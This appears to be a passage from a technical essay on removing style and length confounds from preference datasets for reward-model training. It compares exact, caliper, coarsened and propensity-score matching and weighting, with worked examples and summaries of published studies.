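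Yamamoto and Kawahara point out that dropping the pairs that differ only in style still leaves the reference style on the chosen side of every remaining pair. Only an opposing gradient of equal size can cancel the resulting pull towards that style. So they keep the style-only pairs, reverse their labels and give each one a weight of p/(1 − p), where p is the share of all pairs whose rejected response is factually wrong. If two pairs in five have a factual difference, the other three each get a weight of 2/3, and the total pull towards the reference style is 2 − 3 × 2/3 = 0.

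This is across-pair balancing done with reversed labels and weights instead of selection. One advantage is that nobody has to list the elements of style in advance. But the style differences cancel exactly only at the start of training, and only if they are the same in every pair. Yamamoto and Kawahara acknowledge that the method does not remove leakage. If factual and stylistic differences are correlated across pairs, it depends on stopping training before the model has moved far from its starting point.

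### Balance within each domain

The two responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so they are exactly matched on it. Any part of the score that depends only on the prompt cancels when one response's score is subtracted from the other's. A maths answer is never compared with a cooking recipe, though responses to an open-ended prompt can still cover different subjects.

Subtraction removes the prompt's influence only if that influence is additive, meaning that the prompt raises or lowers both scores by the same amount. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that it rarely is. In their example, a summary should be more concise than a piece of creative writing. The prompt changes the value of a response's features, and a reward model that reads the prompt can learn a different length preference for each type of task.

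In the bullet-list case from Curci and colleagues, the average feature difference is +0.5 for maths problems and −0.5 for casual questions, which cancel in the total. If the linear model has a separate list weight for each domain, the gradient for each weight at the start of training is −½ times the domain's share of the data times its average feature difference. For maths, which is half the data, that is −½ × ½ × 0.5, or −0.125, and for casual questions it is +0.125. The maths weight therefore rises and the casual weight falls from the first step, whereas a single weight shared by both domains would have a gradient of zero.

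This problem is closely related to Simpson's paradox, which *Active & Passive Causal Inference* (Im and Cho, 2023) illustrates with graduate admissions. Overall, 40% of the men who applied were admitted and 25% of the women. Men also had the higher admission rate in natural science (80% versus 46%), but women had the higher rate in social science (20% versus 4%), which the overall figures don't show.

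Across-pair balancing therefore has to work within each domain, and the dataset's maker has to decide what the domains are. Yamamoto and Kawahara faced a mild version of this problem with two answer formats, multiple choice and free text. Their single weight cancels the style difference over the whole dataset, but it would leave a remainder in each format if factual errors were more common in one than in the other. They had used every question in both formats, and the error shares were almost identical (0.334 and 0.336), which kept the remainder below 0.5% of the style gradient from one group of pairs. Error shares are unlikely to match so closely in a general-purpose dataset with dozens of overlapping topics. Exact within-pair matching avoids the problem, because a difference of zero in every pair is also zero in every domain, however the domains are defined.

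Neither method can fix one kind of imbalance, because it does not lie in the responses. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use "confounding" to mean that something about the labeller affects both the prompts and the preferences. For example, medical experts ask more specialized questions and also prefer more technical answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this on HH-RLHF, which has one set of prompts judged for helpfulness and another judged for harmlessness. They used an augmented version in which both sets have labels for both criteria. When the training data used only the original combinations, all three of their reward models had just under 55% accuracy on the swapped ones, such as harmlessness judgments on prompts from the helpfulness set. Accuracy rose as they mixed more swapped combinations into the training data.

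A synthetic dataset could easily have the same flaw if its maker applies a harmlessness rubric to provocative prompts and a helpfulness rubric to everything else. To fix this, the judge would have to apply both rubrics to both sets of prompts, so that the labelling criterion varies within each type of prompt. Equalizing the length and format of the responses would not help.

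## Exact, caliper and coarsened matching on measured features

In medical research, a researcher can search the sample for any untreated patient who is similar to a treated one. In a preference dataset, both responses must answer the same prompt, so a chosen response usually has only one possible partner. Within-pair matching on an existing dataset therefore filters the data, keeping only pairs whose responses are close enough on some measured surface features. Researchers can search for matches only if each prompt has several responses, or if they match whole pairs with other pairs.

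### Exact matching

Exact matching requires one or more features with few possible values, such as the number of list items or a topic label. It keeps a pair only if the two responses have the same value on every feature. A classifier that uses only these features then does no better than chance at predicting the preferred response.

The main drawback is lost data. In the earlier bullet-list example, exact matching on list use would keep only the 38% of pairs that are ties.

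Exact matching discards more pairs with each added feature. Stuart cites a 1947 study that started with 671 treated and 523 untreated people and found only 23 pairs that agreed on six categorical variables. That study could match a treated person with any untreated person, whereas a chosen response can be matched only with the rejected response in its pair. If the two responses agreed on each of six features half the time, independently, one pair in 64 would remain. Real losses should be smaller because formatting features tend to occur together.

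Exact matching works poorly for token counts because two answers of about 200 tokens rarely have exactly the same length, and a one-token difference doesn't matter. Responses with equal counts can also differ visibly, for instance when both have three list items but the chosen response's items are whole paragraphs.

### Calipers

For a feature such as length, a caliper is more practical. With a caliper of c tokens, a pair stays in the dataset if

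|ℓ_c − ℓ_r| ≤ c,

where ℓ_c and ℓ_r are the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses. The makers of Olmo 3, an open language model, used a limit of 100 tokens. A relative limit, such as 25% of the longer response, may be more sensible when lengths vary a lot, since 50 extra tokens nearly double a 60-token answer but hardly change a 1,000-token one.

A caliper limits the size of the difference within a pair but not its direction. If the chosen response is 20 tokens longer in every pair, a caliper of 100 tokens removes no pairs, and a rule that picks the longer response is still right every time.

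Even so, a tight caliper can help. In the linear model from the previous section, the first update to the length weight is proportional to the average length difference, so a caliper makes the update smaller without changing its direction. How much of the effect remains in practice probably depends on how finely a reward model can detect length. It may not detect a two-token difference among the other differences between two texts, but it probably can detect an 80-token one. Anyone worried about the direction of the update can apply the caliper and then use across-pair balancing on the remaining pairs.

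### Coarsened exact matching

Iacus, King and Porro (2012), in *Causal Inference without Balance Checking*, describe a method that matches exactly on bins instead of on the original values. The idea is much older than the name "coarsened exact matching": King, in *Matching without Balance Checking*, traces its first use to many decades before the statistician William Cochran studied a version of it. The algorithm has five steps:

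1. Divide each variable into bins, for example ages into ten-year groups.
2. Sort the units into strata, so that all units in a stratum share the same bin on every variable.
3. Discard any stratum that does not contain at least one treated and one untreated unit.
4. Weight the remaining units to allow for unequal numbers, or draw equal numbers of treated and untreated units at random from each stratum.
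5. Drop the bins and continue with the original values.

Under the weighting option, every treated unit gets a weight of 1, and an untreated unit in stratum s gets

w = (m_C / m_T) × (m_T^s / m_C^s).

Here m_T and m_C are the total numbers of matched treated and untreated units, and m_T^s and m_C^s are the numbers in stratum s. An untreated unit gets more weight in a stratum where such units are scarce. After weighting, the untreated group has the same distribution across strata as the treated group.

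The width of a variable's bins limits how far apart matched units can be on that variable, and widening them does not loosen the limit on any other variable. Unlike calipers, bins can also follow natural boundaries. In an example from Iacus and colleagues, a caliper of five years of education could match a college dropout with a first-year graduate student, whereas bins based on degrees would separate them. A caliper of two list items could match plain prose with a two-item list. If the presence of a list matters more than its length, responses without a list should have their own bin.

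The corresponding weakness is that bins separate close values on either side of a boundary. With 50-token bins starting at 100, responses of 100 and 149 tokens match, but responses of 149 and 151 tokens do not. When the boundaries are arbitrary, Iacus and colleagues suggest shifting them all together a few times and using the version that keeps the most data. Their software tries three positions by default, because they found little benefit in trying more.

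Coarsened exact matching can be applied within pairs or across them. Within pairs, the units are responses, and a pair is kept if both of its responses fall in the same bins. Like a caliper, this does not control the direction of any difference within a bin. In a length bin of 100–149 tokens, the chosen response could be longer in every pair, by up to 49 tokens.

Matching across pairs treats each preference pair as a unit. It matches pairs in which the longer response won with pairs in which the shorter one won, based on the size of the length difference. One way to do this is to sort the pairs into 10-token bins by that difference and keep equal numbers from each group in each bin. This is coarsened exact matching with one-to-one subsampling, although it is usually called length balancing.

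The bins also limit the remaining imbalance. Suppose a bin covers differences of 21 to 30 tokens. In the worst case, every longer winner is 30 tokens longer than the losing response, and every shorter winner is 21 tokens shorter. With equal numbers of each, the average difference is (30 − 21)/2 = 4.5 tokens. The same limit applies to every 10-token bin, and therefore to the whole dataset.

More data does not remove this remainder. Wan (2026), in *Examining the Efficacy of Coarsened Exact Matching*, shows that as the sample grows, the difference between the two groups inside a bin settles at a fixed value, which is rarely zero. Medical researchers can correct for it afterwards with a regression on the original values, if the regression has the right form, but ordinary reward model training has no such step. An average difference of at most 4.5 tokens seems tolerable for length, but bins of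 100 tokens would allow almost 50.

MatchIt, a widely used R package, sets the number of bins by Sturges' rule by default, which gives log₂(n) + 1 bins, rounded up, for n units. That makes 10 bins for 300 units, as Wan notes, and only about 20 for 265,000 pairs, the size of the dataset that Geng and colleagues built. If the length differences ranged from 0 to 1,000 tokens, each of the 20 bins would be about 50 tokens wide, and a single pair with an extreme difference could widen all of them.

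The Freedman-Diaconis rule, which Iacus and colleagues also offer, sets the bin width at 2 × IQR / n^(1/3), where IQR is the range of the middle half of the data. With an IQR of 200 tokens, the same dataset would have bins about 6 tokens wide. The two rules differ by a factor of eight because both were designed for drawing histograms and neither accounts for the differences a reward model can detect. Iacus and colleagues recommend using knowledge of the variable to choose bins where possible, which seems right here too.

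### A worked example

In an invented dataset of 100 pairs, length and bullet lists are confounds because chosen responses tend to be longer and have a list more often. To balance both across pairs, we first group the pairs into strata without looking at their labels. We define each stratum by the size of the length difference and by whether only the longer response has a list, only the shorter one does, or the two are alike (both have one or neither does). We then count how often the longer and the shorter response won in each stratum.

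| Length difference (tokens) | Which response has a list | Longer won | Shorter won | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Only the longer | 8 | 4 | 4 + 4 |
| 1–10 | Only the shorter | 2 | 4 | 2 + 2 |
| 1–10 | Both or neither | 10 | 8 | 8 + 8 |
| 11–20 | Only the longer | 12 | 4 | 4 + 4 |
| 11–20 | Only the shorter | 3 | 2 | 2 + 2 |
| 11–20 | Both or neither | 11 | 6 | 6 + 6 |
| 21–30 | Only the longer | 13 | 2 | 2 + 2 |
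| 21–30 | Only the shorter | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 21–30 | Both or neither | 7 | 2 | 2 + 2 |
| **Total** | | **68** | **32** | **60** |

Before matching, a rule that picks the longer response is right in 68 of the 100 pairs. In 39 pairs only the chosen response has a list, and in 17 only the rejected one does. A rule that picks the response with the list and guesses on the other 44 pairs is therefore right 61% of the time.

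For each stratum, we keep all the pairs in the smaller group and draw the same number at random from the larger one. In the first row, we keep all four shorter winners and four of the eight longer winners. The next-to-last stratum has no shorter winners, so we drop both of its pairs. This leaves 30 longer and 30 shorter winners. In 14 of the 60 pairs, only the chosen response has a list, and in another 14, only the rejected one does, so both rules are now at 50%.

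Within every stratum the longer response wins exactly half the time, so a classifier that sees only the stratum and which response is longer cannot predict the winner better than chance, however complex it is. Balancing each feature separately would not guarantee this, because a classifier could still use combinations of length and lists.

Balancing only the three length bins and ignoring lists would keep slightly more data, 64 pairs. The list rule would then be right about 55% of the time on average, down from 61%, because longer responses in this dataset are more likely to have lists. Part of the list confound would remain.

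Weighting discards fewer pairs than subsampling, but the standard formula needs a change. Medical studies average each group separately, so it doesn't matter if one group is larger, but in preference training all the pairs contribute to one loss. Removing the unmatched stratum leaves 66 longer winners, which we call the treated group, and 32 shorter winners. The formula gives each of the two shorter winners in the seventh row a weight of (32/66) × (13/2) ≈ 3.2. Together they count for 6.3, less than half as much as the 13 longer winners there.

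Leaving out the factor m_C/m_T solves this. Each of those two shorter winners then gets a weight of 6.5, and the groups balance. However, two possibly mislabelled pairs would then have as much influence as 13 others. It is safer to leave those two at a weight of 1 and give each of the 13 longer winners a weight of 2/13. This has the same effect on average as subsampling, and 98 of the 100 pairs still contribute.

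Unequal quality gaps can still produce a length penalty in the matched dataset. Adding a judge's estimate of the gap as another binned variable might reduce this penalty, though this is extrapolated from the linear model.

Each added variable also splits the data further. Iacus and colleagues point out that 20 variables with only two bins each produce more than a million strata, so 10,000 independent observations would be spread too thinly for any matching method. Real variables are usually correlated, which puts more observations in the same strata. An ordinary database query can sort even a very large dataset, because it only has to tabulate strata that contain data.

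### Matching at generation time

People who generate their own preference data can avoid some of these losses by making the responses similar. For example, they can sample several responses to each prompt and look for a pair that meets the matching criteria. Eight responses give 28 possible pairs, so if one pair in ten met the criteria, a prompt would have 2.8 usable pairs on average, while a dataset with two responses per prompt would lose nine prompts in ten.

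Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, used this approach to teach a model that summarizes hospital stays to make fewer claims that contradict the patient's records. A summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong, so choosing the summary with fewer errors would also tend to reward saying little.

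For each of 2,160 prompts, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote eight summaries, and a second model checked every claim against the records. The researchers kept a pair only if the two summaries differed by at most six claims. The chosen summary also had to score clearly higher overall and contain few suspected errors, and the rejected one had to contain at least one strongly suspected error. These criteria yielded 1,513 pairs.

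A caliper of six claims is loose for summaries that averaged about 18 claims in the test set. Still, the chosen summaries averaged only 0.13 more claims than the rejected ones. The caliper alone could not have ensured such a small difference. The scoring formula also affected the direction of the difference by rewarding supported claims and penalizing errors and repetition.

Liu and colleagues then removed the claim matching, the reward for coverage and the penalties for repetition and stock phrases, all at once. The chosen summaries now had 1.56 fewer claims than the rejected ones. After training on these pairs, GPT-4o judged 8.6% of the model's claims to be contradicted by the evidence, compared with 7.4% for the full method. The number of supported claims per summary fell from 13.1 to 12.4, and the repetition measure rose from 0.018 to 0.090.

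These results favour the controls as a group but do not isolate the effect of matching. The rise in repetition is probably due more to the missing repetition penalty, since a model trained on randomly chosen and labelled pairs had a similar score of 0.084. Although the training pairs had nearly equal claim counts, the trained model's summaries in the main experiment were 16% longer than the untrained model's.

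The other approach is to write one response and edit it into its partner. Wherever the editor leaves the text alone, the partner keeps the original's wording, tone and structure, including features that filtering can't control because nobody thought to measure them.

*VAPR* (Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2025) built 30,000 such pairs for models that answer questions about images. The chosen response was an existing reference answer, and GPT-4o created the rejected response by changing that answer just enough to make it wrong. For example, "There are four planes visible in the image" became a sentence about six planes. On average, the two responses were 6 word edits apart, compared with 30 to 97 in four earlier datasets, and their lengths differed by 3 tokens, compared with 15 to 27.

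The small length difference still ran mostly in one direction. Wadhawan and colleagues report that the chosen response was longer in 21% of pairs, by an average of 10 tokens, and the rejected response was longer in 79%, by an average of 1 token. By these figures, a rule that picks the shorter response would be right 79% of the time, even though chosen responses were about 1.3 tokens longer on average (0.21 × 10 − 0.79 × 1). However, the 79% may include ties, because the two shares add up to 100% and many edits, such as replacing one colour with another, should leave the length unchanged.

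Editing can introduce confounds of its own. If GPT-4o often used purple as the wrong colour, the word "purple" would predict rejection. To avoid this, the researchers kept a list of recently overused colours and numbers that the editor could not use. A false answer may also be less plausible than the true one, even to someone who has not seen the image. In one pair, the edit turned a white living room turquoise, and most people would guess white.

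The two responses to a yes-or-no question cannot share a first word, because the edit turns one answer into the other. For these questions, Wadhawan and colleagues used across-pair balancing, though not under that name, by making "yes" and "no" correct equally often. Models of this kind tend to say "yes" too much, and training reduced this tendency so far that the models answered "no" more often than "yes" on a test of such questions. Wadhawan and colleagues credit better perception, but training on pairs with opposite answers could also have contributed by overcorrecting the existing bias.

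Models trained on these pairs outperformed both the untrained models and models trained on earlier preference datasets on eight of ten benchmarks. This is encouraging, but the datasets also differed in their questions and kinds of errors, so matching may not explain the gains. The ablation replaced GPT-4o with an open model as the editor. The average length difference doubled to 6 tokens and the edit distance rose to 10 words, while the trained models kept 99% of the performance. Both versions were closely matched, so the ablation provides little evidence of how much matching helped. A better test would train models on the same wrong answers with padding added. The paper includes a few such padded answers as illustrations, so this test should be feasible.

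The feature to control in *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (Hossain and Karmaker, 2026) was the number of items in a list. The task gives a model two accounts of the same event and asks for all the statements that overlap, conflict or appear in only one account. The chosen response was the correct list. The rejected response came from a weak model or, if that model had produced nothing suitable, was made by slightly altering the correct list.

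The errors were missing items, extra items and replacements, in which a wrong item takes the place of a right one. Replacements don't change the list's length, so Hossain and Karmaker gave them the largest share, about half. For missing and extra items in the weak model's lists, they set a caliper of 25% of the correct list's length, with a minimum of one item. A correct list of 20 items could be paired with a rejected list of 15 to 25.

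Their target proportions allow a simple check of the direction, if we assume that replacements always keep the count the same:

| Type of statement | Replacements | Missing items | Extra items | Best accuracy from list size alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Conflict | 45% | 15% | 40% | 62.5% |
| Unique to one account | 55% | 30% | 15% | 57.5% |

For conflicts, picking the shorter list is right in the 40% of pairs where the rejected list has extra items and in half of the 45% where the lists are the same size, for a total of 62.5%. For overlaps, missing and extra items cancel out, so the same rule does no better than chance. The dataset therefore matches list size within about half of the pairs and balances it across the rest, but this balancing works fully only for overlaps.

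Hossain and Karmaker did not ablate the size control. DPO on these pairs improved overlap extraction in all four models they trained, but three of the four extracted conflicts less well than with prompting alone. The largest model's F1 score on conflicts fell from 22.7 to 18.6. Hossain and Karmaker suggest that paired responses differing in only a few items may give too weak a signal.

Too much similarity is a risk. Wadhawan and colleagues found that in one earlier dataset, where the same model wrote both responses, 20% of the pairs were duplicates, and the trained model ranked the pairs correctly only about half the time. But it is unclear whether similarity explains the result for conflicts. The lists used as correct answers averaged about two items for conflicts and eight for overlaps, so one wrong item changed a larger part of a conflict response. The bias towards shorter lists could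 also have contributed. So could errors in the lists used as correct answers, since human annotators agreed with them less often for conflicts than for any other type. Training the same models on conflict pairs with equal shares of missing and extra items would help separate these explanations.

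## Propensity scores when there are many features

Coarsened matching runs short of pairs as the number of features grows. A propensity score replaces the features with a single number, the estimated probability that a unit belongs to the treated group. Two units can then match even if they differ on every feature, as long as their estimated probabilities are the same.

### Why one number can be enough

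For a unit with covariates X and treatment W (1 if treated, 0 if not), the propensity score is

e(X) = P(W = 1 | X).

Among units with the same propensity score, the covariates have the same distribution in the treated and untreated groups. Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin proved this result, called the balancing property, in 1983. The proof follows from the definition of the score. Each unit with a score of 0.8 had an 80% chance of treatment given its covariates, so 80% of all units with that score should be treated. Knowing a unit's covariates as well as its score doesn't change that 80%. The covariates therefore carry no information about treatment among these units, so they have the same distribution in both groups.

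Matching on the propensity score balances the covariates across groups, but the individuals in a matched pair can still differ. An old man and a young woman might both have a score of 0.3 and be paired. Bestehorn, Bestehorn and colleagues (2018) point out in *A deterministic balancing score algorithm to avoid common pitfalls* that the propensity score is the coarsest summary of the covariates that still balances the groups, while the full list of covariates is the finest.

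### A score for preference pairs

To adapt this to preference data, we need a treatment that varies from pair to pair. "Chosen" does not vary if the dataset always stores the chosen response first. One way round this has four steps:

1. Put the two responses of each pair in random order and call them A and B.
2. Compute the feature differences d, meaning A's length, list items and so on minus B's.
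3. Fit a model that predicts from d whether A is the chosen response. A logistic regression would be e(d) = σ(θ·d), where θ holds one weight per feature. It has no intercept, because swapping A and B must turn a score of 0.8 into 0.2.
4. Score each pair with a model fitted on other pairs, so that the pair's own label doesn't influence its score.

The fitted model is a surface-only classifier, or equivalently a Bradley-Terry reward model whose only inputs are surface features. It predicts which response in each pair was chosen, unless the score is exactly 0.5. Matching then balances the pairs it predicts correctly against those it predicts incorrectly.

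Suppose the model adds 0.01 to the log odds for each extra token and 0.69 for having a list when the other response has none. In one pair, the chosen response is 70 tokens longer and has the only list, so its log odds are 0.70 + 0.69 = 1.39 and its score is 0.8. In another pair, neither response has a list and the rejected one is 139 tokens longer, so the chosen response scores 0.2. Although the two pairs offset each other on the score, their length differences sum to −69 tokens and their list differences to +1. These remainders cancel only over many such matches.

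If the model is well calibrated, the favoured response is the chosen one in about 80 of every 100 pairs where it scores 0.8. There are several ways to bring the two groups level:

| Method | 80 pairs, favoured response chosen | 20 pairs, favoured response rejected | Effective number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsampling | keep 20 | keep 20 | 40 |
| Inverse propensity weights | 80 × 1.25 = 100 | 20 × 5 = 100 | 64 |
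| Overlap weights | 80 × 0.2 = 16 | 20 × 0.8 = 16 | 64 |

An inverse propensity weight is 1 divided by the score of the chosen response, here 1/0.8 or 1/0.2. An overlap weight is 1 minus that score. The last column is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, a standard measure of how much information a weighted sample holds.

Inverse propensity weights and overlap weights differ only when pairs have different scores. If the favoured response scores 0.99, the one exception in 100 pairs gets an inverse propensity weight of 100, so a single mislabelled pair can dominate a training batch. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) names this as the main problem with inverse propensity weighting, because dividing by a small propensity makes the estimate very variable. Overlap weights never exceed 1, so they seem the better choice here.

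If the model is correct, all three methods leave the favoured response winning exactly half the time at every combination of feature differences, so no classifier that uses only those features can beat chance. Subsampling keeps a fraction of about 2(1 − a) of the pairs, where a is the accuracy of the surface-only classifier. It therefore keeps about 90% of the data when that accuracy is 55%, but only about 36% when it is 82%.

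Machine learning researchers already use weights of this kind under other names. The survey *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (2023) classifies a line of work that reweights examples against spurious features as inverse propensity weighting. It calls an example with a high propensity "bias-aligned" because the confounder already explains its label.

Nobody seems to have published a test of propensity matching or weighting on the surface features of preference pairs. The closest experiment is a baseline in *Patterning in Practice* (2026) that weights pairs using length alone. The paper itself proposes a different way to weight pairs from the Skywork collection to make reward models less biased. It reports results on RM-Bench, where the better answer has the more elaborate style in easy items and the worse answer has it in hard items.

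| Training weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6% | 70.0% | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| Proposed method | 74.0% | 68.7% | 54.3% | 72.5% |
| Length only | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% | 64.6% |

The length-only weights overcorrected so much that the reward model went from favouring elaborate answers to penalizing them. It also lost over nine points on RewardBench 2, a general test. But this was a single run, and the researchers set the strength of the weights to match the proposed method's, whereas a propensity model would have set it from how well length predicts the label. So the result mostly shows that the strength of the weights matters a lot.

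### When the features include the target quality

A propensity score can handle hundreds of features, but it would be a mistake to give the model everything available, including text embeddings (lists of numbers that summarize a text's meaning). The method removes whatever the model can use to predict the label, and embeddings can encode correctness or honesty as well as style.

Suppose a judge picks the correct answer in 90 of 100 pairs. If correctness is among the features and the responses are otherwise alike, correct answers have a propensity score of 0.9. Inverse propensity weighting gives the 90 correct labels a weight of 1.11 each and the 10 wrong labels a weight of 10 each, so half the weight falls on errors. Subsampling has the same effect because it keeps 10 pairs of each kind. A reward model trained on either version can't learn from it to prefer correct answers.

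Embeddings are close to the worst features to use in a propensity score. A typical reward model is a language model with a linear layer on its last internal representation, trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. A logistic regression on embedding differences is nearly the same model, so balancing everything it can predict would remove most of what a reward model could learn from the data.

It is safer to use only features that somebody can name and defend as irrelevant, though which features qualify depends on the dataset. Whether a response is a refusal is probably irrelevant in a maths dataset, but in a harmlessness dataset it is close to the target quality. Where some pairs have gold answers, the score can be checked by comparing how often the chosen response is correct before and after weighting. If the share falls towards one half, the score has captured the target quality.

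Leaving quality out does not fully solve the problem, because surface features can be proxies for it. If better answers are longer, balancing can create a length penalty, as in the earlier example with the careful judge.

### The dispute over propensity matching

Many medical and social researchers match on propensity scores, but King and Nielsen (2019) argue in *Why Propensity Scores Should Not Be Used for Matching* that this often makes the groups less alike.

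Their argument compares two kinds of experiment. In a completely randomized experiment, a coin flip decides each person's treatment, so the covariates balance only on average. In a fully blocked experiment, researchers group people with identical covariates and then randomize within each group, so the covariates balance exactly. Matching directly on covariates tries to approximate the fully blocked experiment. Propensity score matching can only approximate the completely randomized one, because people with equal scores may still have different covariates.

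Researchers often tighten the caliper on the score, hoping for better matches. King and Nielsen argue that once the data resemble a randomized experiment, this discards people more or less at random, which makes balance worse. In their simplest example, each group has one man and one woman, so the groups are perfectly balanced. Dropping one person at random from each group leaves a man in one group and a woman in the other half the time, so balance is worse on average.

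They found the same pattern in real data. In a study of civic education in Kenya with 3,141 survey responses, propensity matching gave worse balance than no matching at all, and each tightening of the caliper made it worse. In a study of sudden cuts in foreign aid, matching helped at first, but tightening the caliper further undid the gain. Matching on the covariates directly, whether by distance or in bins, kept improving balance in both studies. They saw similar patterns in almost all of more than 20 unpublished datasets.

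Wan (2024), in *Propensity Score Matching*, replies that this imbalance is only due to chance. If two people have the same score, the treated one is as likely to be older as younger, so the differences cancel over many matches. King and Nielsen's measure averages the distances between individuals, which can't cancel because they are never negative. As pruning shrinks the sample, chance differences grow, just as they do in small randomized trials. Wan also sees no reason to keep pruning, since earlier research found that a caliper of 0.2 standard deviations on the log odds of the score removes over 90% of the confounding bias.

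The two sides also disagree about bias. King and Nielsen simulated an analyst who fits 512 regression models to the matched data and reports the largest effect. Once pruning with propensity scores had passed the useful point, further pruning made the 512 estimates vary more and the largest one exaggerate the effect more. Wan objects that picking the largest of many estimates is biased even in a randomized trial.

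In the later paper, Wan criticizes coarsened exact matching in turn. Wan argues that differences inside a bin are systematic, so more data does not remove them, and that narrower bins leave too few matches when there are many covariates. In simulations with 5,000 subjects and up to seven covariates, Wan found better balance with propensity matching. However, the simulations used a correctly specified propensity model and measured balance by averaging signed differences over many simulated datasets. Positive and negative differences can cancel in that average, so it can hide a large imbalance in any single dataset, and most researchers have only one.

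In this dispute, the argument about chance matters for training a reward model, but the argument about 512 regressions does not, because a reward model's developer has no effect to estimate or report. Preference datasets are large, which supports Wan's position on chance. If length differences have a standard deviation of 200 tokens, the average difference left by chance among n matched pairs is around 200/√n. For 30,000 pairs that is 1.2 tokens, less than the worst case of 4.5 tokens for coarsened matching with 10-token bins. King and Nielsen concede that propensity matching does less harm when very large samples remain.

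But a reward model can learn a separate length preference for each kind of prompt. In a domain with 300 matched pairs, the length difference expected by chance is about 12 tokens, and pruning to 75 pairs would double it. King and Nielsen's warning against needless pruning therefore still applies to small domains.

Wan's two criticisms of coarsened matching apply to reward models as well.

A wrong propensity model would be my biggest worry with synthetic preference data, though it worries me least in medicine, because a reward model is far more flexible than a logistic regression.

 

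In the earlier dataset, lists mark the chosen response in maths and the rejected one in conversation. A logistic regression without information about the prompt gives lists a weight of zero and every pair a score of 0.5, so matching changes nothing. A reward model can still predict 75% of the labels. The propensity model needs a separate list weight for each domain to account for this difference. Coarsened matching within each domain would account for it without any model.

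A further objection is that the result can depend on which units get discarded. Bestehorn and colleagues matched German heart patients who had had one of two valve procedures, using records of 17,427 people. They obtained 1,502 pairs identical on all 19 covariates, with a death rate of 4.9% for one procedure and 2.2% for the other. When they sorted the same records differently, the software picked other, equally valid partners, and the rates became 2.8% and 2.1%, no longer a significant difference. They solve this by averaging over all valid matchings. For preference pairs, this amounts to weighting. In the example with 80 and 20 pairs, averaging over every possible draw gives each of the 80 a weight of 0.25.

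King and Nielsen exempt weighting from their criticism. Weighting discards no data, so it avoids the problems that pruning can cause, but it has a different problem in large neural networks.

### Weighting and subsampling in large networks

The best-known evidence comes from image classification. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks to tell blond from non-blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Gender is a confound because few of the blond people are men. The researchers split the photographs into four groups by hair colour and gender, and measured the error rate in the group where it was highest.

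The researchers first gave the rare groups more weight. The smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. Larger networks fitted the training data perfectly, but their worst-group error rose above 60%. The researchers then subsampled, cutting every group to the size of the smallest. This left 3.4% of the data, yet a large network trained on it had a worst-group error of 15.1%. Its average error was 11.1%, about the same as the small weighted network's 11.3%.

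This happens because training continues after a model classifies every training example correctly. In the linear case, continued training with the logistic loss moves the model towards the boundary that is as far as possible from the nearest examples. That boundary depends on which examples are in the dataset, not on their weights. A network can then rely on gender for most photographs and memorize the few blond men. Subsampling removes the majority examples that made this shortcut easy to learn.

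It is unclear how far this applies to preference data. Developers often train reward models for only one or a few passes over the data to avoid memorization. In the linear model used earlier, a pair's weight multiplies its gradient, so weights affect training while the model is still getting pairs wrong and should matter less the longer training continues. Sagawa and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which weighting helped networks with strong regularization, a penalty that discourages memorization.

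Choosing the amount of regularization using held-out data with the same confound as the training data tends to result in too little. In *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*, Loghmani (2025) trained models to predict click rates for news headlines from historical records, in which the month of publication was a likely confounder, and tested them on randomized comparisons of headlines. For the largest model, a penalty of 18,000 performed best on held-out historical data, but 50,000 performed best on the randomized test. Larger models generally needed stronger penalties.

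Overlap weights look reasonable for a reward model trained briefly, and they keep more of the data than subsampling does. For long training runs, subsampling is safer. A direct comparison would need only one dataset and one set of scores.

### Causal corrections for preference data

Several published methods do apply causal corrections to preference learning, but they mostly target confounds outside the text of the responses.

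*CausalRM*, by Wang, Pan and colleagues, uses propensities in a different sense. It trains reward models on feedback that users leave in ordinary use, and weights that feedback by the estimated probability that a user gives any at all. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) describes the underlying problem with one such signal, copying. A user copies a response only if they like it and also bother to act.

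Suppose users like 60% of both code and prose answers, but copy half of the code they like and a tenth of the prose. They will copy 30% of the code answers and 6% of the prose, which makes code look five times as popular. Dividing by the propensities, 0.5 and 0.1, restores 60% for both. This corrects for who responds and when. If people genuinely like padded answers, it leaves that preference in place. (An unrelated method, from *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, is also called CausalRM. It changes the reward model's internal representation and not the data.)

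*Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) combines inverse propensity weights on randomized data with a model that predicts outcomes. The combination still worked when every label in the outcome model's training data was reversed. That robustness depends on randomization, which synthetic preference data usually lacks.

Loghmani's method, DeconfoundLM, estimates how much a known confounder contributes to the outcome and subtracts that contribution before training. One of his experiments shows why this might be needed. He took answers from a question-and-answer site where Monday's posts get higher scores, probably because more people visit then, and added "Happy Monday!" to the start of those posts. After ordinary fine-tuning, 13.7% of a model's answers contained "Happy", roughly the phrase's share of the data, compared with 21.2% after DPO on pairs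 ranked by score.

He tested the correction in a simulation. Models learned to write sports headlines from an outcome equal to the headline's sentiment plus 0.1 times its topic's popularity, plus noise. In one setting, popularity was unrelated to sentiment. In the other, popularity fell by 10.5 for each one-point increase in sentiment, so the outcome changed by 1 − 1.05 = −0.05 per point and positive headlines looked slightly worse. The table shows the resulting headlines' average sentiment, which started at 0.450.

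| Reward used in training | Popularity unrelated to sentiment | Popularity tied to sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| True sentiment plus noise | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Raw outcome | 0.727 | 0.493 |
| Raw outcome, popularity as an extra input | 0.822 | 0.521 |
| DeconfoundLM | 0.842 | 0.850 |

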